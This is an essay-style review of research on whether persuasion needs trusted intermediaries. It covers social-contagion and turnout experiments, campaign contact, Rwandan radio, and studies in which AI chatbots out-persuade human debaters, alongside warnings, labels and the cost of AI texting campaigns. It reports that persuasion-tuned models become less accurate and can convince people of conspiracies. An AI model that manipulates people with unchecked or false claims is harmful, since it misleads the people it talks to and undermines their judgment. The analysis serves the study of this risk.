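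Centola's *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010) tested whether a behaviour spreads further through clustered networks or random ones. He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each of them anonymous "health buddies". In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were also buddies with one another, while in the others the connections were random. Whenever someone registered for a health forum, their buddies got an email about it. Registration reached about 54 percent of people in the clustered networks, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. People in the clustered networks were more likely to hear about the forum from several buddies, and the repeated signals made them more likely to join. A rumour, by contrast, should travel faster through random connections, because they reach new parts of the network sooner.

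Complex contagion means that a lone outside voice cannot start some behaviours in most people, but Centola's experiment does not show that the additional voices must be trusted, as the necessity view claims. The buddies in the experiment were strangers who could not talk to one another, and participants responded to the number who had joined without having any particular reason to trust them. Registering for a free forum is also much easier than joining a demonstration, where people would probably care more about who else was going.

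### Friends and turnout

The best evidence that friends matter concerns voter turnout. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomised what American adults saw when they opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and up to six pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message.

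The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records instead of relying on self-reports. The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. Without the faces, its estimated effect was zero. The two messages were otherwise identical, so the faces seem to have made the difference, and the experiment is one of the few that come close to the ideal test of step 2. However, the zero estimate is imprecise because the group that saw no faces was much smaller. The data are consistent with an effect of up to about half a percentage point in either direction.

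Bond and colleagues also looked for effects on the friends of people who saw the message. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook and counted roughly the top 7 percent as close. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on turnout. Users had about ten close friends on average, so these small effects added up. The researchers estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population.

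The indirect estimate deserves more caution than the direct one. The researchers say their cut-off for a close friend was arbitrary, and the effect per friend is only a little larger than chance could have produced. They also cannot say how the effect spread. Some friends may have seen a post, and others may have heard about it in conversation. But Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found that turnout rose among the close friends of people who got the message (*Social influence and political mobilization*). *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference talk on the two experiments, also concluded that strong ties were instrumental.

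Smaller field trials point the same way. In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. About 60 percent of the increase in voting passed to the other voter in the home, who had never met the canvasser. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein and colleagues (2021) studied an app that helped people text their friends a reminder to vote in the 2018 midterms. They estimate that a friend's text raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Bond and colleagues cite an earlier review of experiments in which emails urging people to vote had no effect on turnout. But the app's users chose whom to text, and probably picked friends who would listen.

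All of these studies measure turnout, where friends have an easier task than changing someone's opinion. Most people already think voting is good, so a friend only has to remind them or make them feel that others will notice. None of the experiments tested whether friends can persuade someone that, for example, a basic income is a good idea. The Facebook experiment also doesn't clearly separate the influence of a trusted person from that of a direct message, because Facebook delivered the message itself and showed pictures of friends who had clicked a button but had not written to anyone.

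### Letters, advertisements and strangers at the door

If step 2 is right, strangers should struggle to change votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, advertisements and visits from American campaigns, and added nine of their own. Contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. Their best guess is that it persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading of the data is one in 175.

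The nine new experiments mattered because earlier studies of personal visits had been small and imprecise. Kalla and Broockman worked with an organisation whose canvassers asked voters which issue concerned them most, introduced the organisation as independent of any party, and then discussed the candidates' records on that issue. The voters received the message, since a canvasser had discussed it with them at the door, but they still voted the way they would have otherwise.

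Advertisements do slightly better in surveys, where researchers can make sure people watch them. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 people and 49 different advertisements. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and advertisements paid for by candidates did about as well as those paid for by outside groups.

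These results fit the necessity view, but Kalla and Broockman's results for other kinds of election are harder to reconcile with it. In ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, contact from campaigns moved the vote by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with a margin from 1.4 to 5.0. Many of these campaigns used only letters. In one set of twelve mail experiments, on subjects from teachers' pay to property tax, ten of the estimates fell between 1.6 and 2.8 points. Campaign letters are a very impersonal form of persuasion, and a shift of two points can decide a close vote.

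Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, most voters learn what they want to know from the word "Democrat" or "Republican" next to a name, and by the last weeks they have heard the main arguments from both sides. A ballot measure has no such label. This explanation leaves a role for trust, since many voters already rely on a party's guidance. A stranger at the door in October has to compete with that guidance, but has much more room to persuade a voter who has received none from anyone they trust.

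Campaign contact long before a general election often changed people's preferences when researchers measured them straight away, but the effect had gone by election day in the few studies that checked. Some voters could still be persuaded late in the campaign. The canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which kinds of voter responded, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The canvassers were no more trusted than before, so the gain came from talking to different voters.

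### Creators as opinion leaders

Social media creators fall somewhere between a friend and a broadcaster. They reach far more people than a neighbour could, but their followers choose them and may come to feel that they know them. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey found that about one in five American adults regularly gets news from social media influencers, including 37 percent of those aged 18 to 29 and 26 percent of those aged 30 to 49. Pew also found that 77 percent of prominent news influencers had never worked for a news organisation. *Building Capacity to Use Social Media* (2026), from Harvard's Ash Center, cites an estimate of 1.5 million full-time content creators in 2024, 7.5 times as many as in 2020, though most of them presumably never discuss politics.

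Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, ran the most informative experiment on social media creators' influence. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. Some got creators who mostly made political videos, while others got creators who mostly covered subjects such as food, fashion or humour and occasionally explained a policy issue as part of a paid fellowship. A placebo group followed creators with no political content, another group got progressive messages by text and email, and a control group got nothing.

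Recommending creators had little effect on what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz on the creators' non-political content. They watched about 11 to 15 videos by each creator. Around election time, those who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group's. In January they still gave about 10 percentage points more of their donations to liberal causes over conservative ones. Participants who followed political creators were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Neither kind of creator made people more likely to vote.

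An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small, but participants had not watched much. The typical video lasted about a minute, so following five creators added up to an hour or two over four months. Only about a fifth of the mostly apolitical creators' videos touched on politics, so participants who followed them saw about a dozen political videos. Their policy views shifted about as much as those of people who saw several times as many. They also rated their creators as more trustworthy and informative, and the effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed.

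Chmel and colleagues conclude that creators can persuade either by talking about politics a lot or by earning trust and talking about it rarely. The second conclusion is less secure because the experiment randomised which creators people followed, but not how much people trusted them. Apolitical creators may have persuaded more per video because their political videos were rarer, better made or less partisan. Creators also generally had larger effects than text and email, but that may be because a fortnightly message with five bullet points takes much less of a reader's attention than a stream of videos.

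The effect sizes are also harder to interpret because part of the gap between the groups comes from the placebo group becoming more conservative. This probably happened because following more creators led its members to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. A company copying the experiment would have to do without the quizzes, although participants kept watching after the payments stopped.

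Participants had not followed any of these creators before August, so any trust they felt by November had formed within a few months, through short videos, with someone who did not know they existed. For step 2, this suggests that an audience can acquire a new trusted source fairly quickly. An audience can also lose a trusted source. Chmel and colleagues cite Kim and York (2025), who tracked frequent commenters on Instagram influencers' posts and found that loyal followers drifted away when some of those influencers suddenly turned political over the war between Israel and Hamas.

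### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Shifts of a few percentage points in an election may be a poor guide to what propaganda can do in extreme conditions. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station, broadcast hatred of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994 and encouraged its listeners to kill. If a broadcast can lead people to murder their neighbours, it is hard to argue that the media influence people only through trusted friends.

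In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much the radio station RTLM increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the station's signal to some villages, while similar ones nearby could hear it. He compared how many people from each village later faced prosecution for taking part. He attributes roughly 10 percent of participation in the violence to the station, or about 51,000 perpetrators.

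Yanagizawa-Drott then separated the direct effect of hearing the station from its effect through other people. If the broadcasts worked only on those who heard them, a village with poor reception should be unaffected by whether its neighbours could listen. But participation in militia killings rose in villages near those with good reception, and he estimates that this spillover caused more militia violence than direct exposure did. That looks like a two-step flow, but it need not involve persuasion or trust. Militia members from one village could recruit in the next by threatening people, or by convincing them that everybody else was joining, which would fit complex contagion better than friendly advice.

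The estimate has serious critics. It depends on where people could receive the signal, and nobody recorded who listened. It also assumes that hills affected the killing only by blocking the radio, but hills also affect where roads run and how easily armed groups can move. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for such features, but he could not adjust for everything. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) uses qualitative evidence to challenge the result. The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier interviewed convicted perpetrators for *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). Most said they joined because local leaders, neighbours or armed groups recruited them face to face, and few gave radio as the reason.

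Straus's interviews are broadly consistent with the 10 percent estimate. If the station accounted for one perpetrator in ten, the other nine would have taken part without it, and most interviews would contain little about radio. Perpetrators also have reasons to blame pressure from others. On either account, people who were physically present did most of the recruiting.

Even if RTLM's direct effect is real, some of it may have come from the trust or fear that people already felt towards those in power. The station had popular presenters and powerful backers, and listeners could take its broadcasts as a sign that the authorities approved of the killing and would not punish it. An unknown broadcaster using the same script might have had much less influence.

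### What trusted people are needed for

Step 2 fails if it means that people won't accept anything contested unless it comes through someone they trust. Campaign letters changed votes on ballot measures without going through voters' friends. Step 2 holds up better as a claim that trusted people make messages more effective. A Facebook notice brought people to the polls when it showed their friends' faces but had no measurable effect without them, and the creators whom people trusted most seem to have persuaded them most. How much trusted people add depends on what the persuader wants to achieve.

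A persuader hardly needs opinion leaders or friends to make people aware of something. They help to change opinions on an unfamiliar policy, but a stranger can shift a few percent of voters, which may be enough. Many voters are unfamiliar with basic income and with most of the obscure questions that are decided by ballot or in parliament. In the last weeks of a contest between well-known parties, strangers persuade almost no one. It is unclear whether friends would do much better, because the good experiments on friends measure turnout instead of opinion.

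Friends have the clearest advantage in raising turnout. They aren't strictly necessary, since canvassers can also raise it by talking to people at home, but much of the total effect then comes from people the canvassers never meet. In the Facebook experiment, most of the effect was on people other than those who first received the message.

Influence through other people comes closest to being necessary for actions that are dangerous or pointless to take alone, such as an uprising or a mass refusal to obey the law. To get people to take part, a message has to convince them that others will too. A private message from an unknown source is poor evidence of that, while seeing several acquaintances take part is much better evidence. But a broadcast can sometimes convince people without any personal contact, if everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

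This counts against step 4, which says that AI can manipulate a population only through trusted humans. If letters can shift votes on a ballot measure, letters written by AI presumably can too. Most of these effects are small, which is reassuring, but the evidence for that comes from one-way messages or brief, scripted conversations.

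## How far an AI persuades people who did not already trust it

A chatbot, unlike a campaign letter, can answer whatever objection a person raises. If step 2 of the necessity argument is right, it should still struggle to persuade people who have no particular reason to trust it. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, some of which also vary who people believe is talking to them.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

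The hardest test of AI against human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). This revised version of a study by Oxford University and the AI Security Institute reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The effect is the difference between the two groups in points on the agreement scale, not the percentage of voters persuaded.

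The AI moved opinion by about 13 points. The human persuaders did worse, although the researchers had gone to some trouble to find good ones:

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
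| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which proposals everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more the closer they came to matching the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. No individual persuader did far better than the human averages suggest. In the first two experiments, the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

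People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

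A pound is a small stake, and the format favoured the AI over the canvassers, who usually work face to face, where their manner and presence may count for more. On this platform they had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start writing until the other person had replied. The result holds for typed conversation, which is how most people use chatbots.

### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait as long as they did before sending them. They also brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved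 the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

After coaching, the debaters improved by only one point, which could easily be chance. The unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but the slowed-down AI only tied with them.

The researchers think the AI's speed matters because it lets the AI include more facts. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found about 37 for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the slowed-down one. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims almost perfectly predicted how persuasive a group was. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

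This last part is a correlation, and slowing the AI down also changed how the conversation felt. But participants' ratings point the same way. The slower AI's ratings fell most on how strong its arguments seemed and how much people felt they had learned, and about half as much on whether they felt understood.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found the same pattern. It tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and varied the instructions the models received. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to raised persuasion by less than half a point on average,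 so much of the worry about messages tailored to each voter's psychology looks misplaced. This small effect also weakens Mercier's objection that tailored arguments will not spread, because a listener could repeat an argument that works on most people.

The same study is relevant to who could run such a campaign. The researchers had a small open-source model write at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model of the time. Larger models were also more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points.

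Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the finding from policies to candidates in a *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They had chatbots argue for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that the chatbots in Canada and Poland became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Campaign contact rarely changes which candidate people choose late in a general election, so the chatbots' effect on preferences is notable. But Lin and colleagues measured preferences in a survey, while many of the campaign experiments followed people closer to the vote.

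Costello and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and an AI argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it turned to stories and appeals to sympathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by a third, but did not detectably weaken the effect. The researchers suggest that the AI's success may depend on finding the right counter-evidence for each person's belief, not on the volume of claims.

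The two results may not conflict. In the debaters study, slowing the AI down removed two-thirds of its claims and reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points. On the same curve, removing one-third would reduce the effect by roughly 1.5 points, and the conspiracy experiment was too small to detect a drop of less than about 6 points.

The AI may not need a conversation to persuade someone. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full dialogue. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a fixed 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. So 200 words seems to be enough room for a good deal of argument, though Mercier thinks posters and broadcasts have none. These participants were paid to read the messages, however, and a message can't persuade people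 who don't read it.

### Facts that nobody checks

Participants in the debaters study could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. True and false claims went along with a feeling of having learned a lot equally often, and were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

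Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. But the 2025 study found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The method also works for falsehoods, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates.

So participants took the facts on trust, even though they had no history with the source. This fits the weaker reading of step 2, that people will listen to a source unless they have a reason to distrust it. The experiments that change what people know about the source test that reading better.

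### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked all participants to answer the questions again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

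About 14 percent of the AI's effect therefore remained. In the hypothetical campaign described earlier, that rate would leave 2,800 voters instead of 10,000. A campaign could avoid much of the loss by holding the conversations in the last few weeks before the election. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month, and Chen and colleagues found that a little over half remained after five weeks.

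Changes in belief about conspiracy theories seem to last longer than changes in opinion on political issues. Costello and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which the reduction in belief was largely unchanged after two months. One possible reason is that people rarely hear anyone argue about the Apollo flag, so nobody challenges a specific fact that counts against their theory. On immigration or taxes, they hear the other side again within days, and in Zaller's terms, these newer considerations crowd out the chatbot's.

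The effect of repetition is also unclear. A chatbot that people use every week could argue again before the effect of its last argument has worn off. Velez and colleagues gave a chatbot that opportunity in their eight-week field experiment and found little effect, though in many conversations the chatbot had no occasion to make its argument.

### The same words from a different source

Participants in the debaters study did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Several other experiments use the same or nearly the same text and vary only what people believe about its author.

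In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5, and the label made no significant difference. Only 45 percent of the "expert" group later wrote about their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, while 21 percent suspected an AI. Leaving out the suspicious participants did not change the result.

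This shows that the persuasion did not depend on people's attitudes to machines. It does not show that the persuasion worked without trust, because people might respect both an expert and an impartial machine. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison with people who were told nothing about the author. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the third group saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups. Over 90 percent of those who saw a label believed it.

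Attributing the message to a policy expert made it little or no more persuasive than leaving it unlabeled. If people needed a positive reason to trust an author, the unlabeled message should have been the least persuasive. However, the researchers deliberately chose issues that few people had strong feelings about, and they corrected the factual errors in the messages. Earlier evidence on ballot measures suggests that opinions on such issues are the easiest for a stranger to change.

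On a subject closer to people's lives, it did matter whether they thought they were talking to an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with people who had negative attitudes to the vaccine. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected people to be more open with a machine, because it would not judge them and would seem neutral. But participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this seemed to account for much of the difference.

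Some of that gap may come from the design. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been more credulous than the people in the AI group. They also had the chatbot write in a blunter, more human style in both groups, which may have seemed odd from a declared AI. They suggest that their result may also differ from that of Boissin and colleagues because people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, or because people have grown warier of AI since that study.

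The studies by Tomaino found the opposite: people argued back less against a supposed AI and were persuaded more, but they were discussing things like when to exercise. Together, these experiments suggest that an AI label doesn't reduce persuasion, and may even increase it, when little is at stake, but reduces it when people feel threatened. That is a guess from four studies that differ in many other ways. In all four, the AI persuaded people under every label. Even in the study by Ballot and colleagues, the AI labeled as such was clearly more persuasive than a conversation about the fire department.

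Labels have a more consistent effect on pictures than on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. This makes sense, since a picture loses most of its value as evidence if no camera took it, while an argument is the same whether a person or a machine wrote it.

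### Giving people a reason for suspicion

Information about an AI's motives reduces its persuasiveness more than a label that just reads "AI" does. This fits Mercier's account, in which trust depends on a source's motives as well as its competence, because people learn little from the label about whether the source wants to mislead them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of views that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Beforehand, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version also described political donations or statements by Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. All of this was factual, and the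 researchers chose different facts for Democrats and Republicans.

The stronger warning reduced the change in opinion by 28 percent, with a margin from 16 to 40. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34 to 22 percent. A more even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts had a significantly smaller effect. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, the reverse of what Tomaino saw. One of the main ways beliefs about the source affect persuasion may be by changing how much people argue back.

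They also became less willing to discuss their opinions with an AI again. In everyday life this could matter more than the 28 percent, because someone who thinks a chatbot favours the other party can choose not to use it. Politicians have begun to give such warnings for their own reasons, and DiGiuseppe and Robison mention Donald Trump's complaints about "woke" AI.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short, nonpartisan warning reduced AI's effect on people's political attitudes by about 48 percent across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that somebody can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. Also telling people which side the model would take made no further difference. The warning did not significantly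 lower people's trust in AI in general, so it seems to have made them more careful about this kind of conversation in particular. The second experiment is weaker evidence because the general warning's effect there was only borderline. But *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that a 15-minute exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training also made them harder for an AI to persuade, and again a loss of trust in AI did not explain the effect.

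A result from Costello and colleagues seems not to fit. When they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9. But the experiment was too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the effect. There is also reason to expect warnings to do less for conspiracy theories, because being told to watch for one-sided evidence is useful when both sides have some evidence, as with most political issues, and much less useful when the evidence against a theory is overwhelming. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

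Pooling three experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. Among people whose trust was well below average, the AI still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. It also reduced belief among people whose friends and family shared the theory. For those with the most agreement around them, the reduction was 7.3 points, and there was no clear evidence that this was smaller than the reduction for everyone else.

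These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of step 2. A source can change people's minds on a contested subject without first earning their trust, and in several of these experiments an unnamed source did so. The results fit the weaker version better, since a reason for suspicion reduces the source's effect on political questions by between a quarter and a half. But people who had just read that the machine might be manipulating them still shifted their views, though by less.

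Opponents of a manipulation campaign therefore have a cheap defence, if they know about the campaign and can reach the same people first.

### Credibility borrowed from the researchers

Someone who thinks AI manipulation at scale needs trusted human intermediaries can reply that the participants already had a reason to trust the chatbot. People who join a university study know that researchers run it, and probably assume that the researchers would not let a chatbot lie to them. On this account, participants trusted the chatbot because they trusted the researchers, and they would not have that reason to trust a chatbot on an unknown website.

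This is surely partly right. If the university's name already made the messages credible, that would explain why participants accepted so many false claims and why adding an expert's name to a message made no difference. It could also account for part of the 13 points, but it cannot explain the AI's lead over the debaters, who worked on the same platform and had the same advantage.

The warnings provide a rough test of how much the effect depends on borrowed credibility, because participants learn from them that someone in this setting may be trying to manipulate them. If most of the effect came from borrowed credibility, the warnings should have removed most of it, but they removed at most half. The test is imperfect because a warning from the researchers may also reassure people that the researchers are looking after them. None of these experiments varied whether a university, a political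 party or an unknown company ran the conversation, which would measure the effect of borrowed credibility directly.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would not easily explain an effect still visible at the follow-up months later. The lasting effect does not rule out borrowed credibility, though, because a person who believes a figure on a university's authority may go on believing it for years.

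The researchers themselves raise a different limit, warning that the AI's lead "may not extend to persuaders their audience already knows and trusts". Everyone in their experiments was a stranger to everyone else, whereas much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and patients. The debaters had to win people over with what they could type in a quarter of an hour, which favours whoever can offer more information. A friend who knows far less about housing policy might still do better because people already trust them.

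The experiments therefore don't establish whether trusted people are more persuasive than AI, although they show that AI can persuade people without them in a single conversation. The answer might also be different after six months than after 14 minutes, because most of the AI's effect had faded by six months, while a friend would have had many chances to bring the subject up again.

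## How large an audience a persuasive AI gets on its own

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk to an AI. Outside a study, somebody has to start the conversation. The two main ways to do that without help from a trusted person are for a campaign to contact strangers and have an AI talk to whoever answers, or for a company to steer a chatbot that people already use.

### Texting strangers

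Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, calls himself "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign had AI chatbots text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used such chatbots before the midterm elections in November. The chatbots work from material the campaign approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

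Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that one campaign got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour of texting can include long gaps, so they may have spent much less than an hour in conversation.

Other counts are lower. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted undecided voters that a virtual assistant could answer their questions. The group's own figures, reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), work out to about one reply for every 110 people.

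Companies that sell the technology report higher response rates. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, one of them, Vector Political, says that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. But the company also says it sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both sets of figures could be right if each voter received several texts.

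Even an offer of money attracted few people. Yale researchers ran a Facebook advertisement offering a dollar to anyone who would talk about politics with an AI. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw it had even a brief exchange, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal *Science*.

| Invitation | Sent or shown to | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
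| Facebook advertisement offering $1 (虎嗅网) | 8,000 people | 73 held at least two turns of conversation | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin court election (Wisconsin Public Radio) | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
| Vector Political's campaigns (NPR) | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% |
| One midterm campaign (Tadepalli) | Number not given | Replies | 1.7% |

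A more persuasive AI would not necessarily raise these rates. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all campaigns, a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. The reply rate therefore depends mostly on how people feel about political texts. One voter in Cleveland said she got up to five a day and had no idea who was on the other end. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democratic campaigns with technology, doubts that AI can "rescue channels that people already hate".

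Trusted people may have their biggest advantage in getting an audience. Schein and colleagues estimated that a text from a friend raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, which suggests that people treat a text very differently when they know the sender. A campaign may therefore need someone people trust to get them talking to a chatbot, even if the chatbot can then persuade them without being trusted itself.

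### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded if it had to pay to find people willing to talk, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the upper figure as $75, which comes from the version of Chen and colleagues' paper later published in a journal.

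The AI in their experiments was cheaper but not more persuasive. In the first experiment, on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about students who could not afford college. The video moved opinion by 0.349 points on the five-point scale, almost exactly as much as the chatbot, and a similar share of the effect remained after five weeks. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three political issues, real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as a newer model.

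That is a much weaker result than in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where AI beat professional persuaders. Chen and colleagues used older models and told them to build rapport, show compassion and listen, which had worked for human canvassers. Their chatbot typically wrote about 260 words in a whole conversation, less than the AI in the debaters study wrote in an average reply. If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, such short conversations left little room for them. A current model would probably do better, and doubling the effect of each conversation would halve the cost per persuaded voter.

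In the first experiment, the chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign needs seven or eight conversations to persuade one voter, so the estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter works out to roughly $6 to $10 per conversation. Generating the text costs very little, so nearly all of the money would go on finding people to talk to.

This cost advantage is hard to scale, which is why Chen and colleagues did not see chatbots as a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning. A campaign can show an advertisement to more people by buying more airtime, but a chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk to it. If only one voter in a hundred agrees, a campaign in a state with four million voters would get 40,000 conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of winning that person's vote by 13 percentage points, the campaign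 would win over about 5,000 people.

### What people discuss with chatbots

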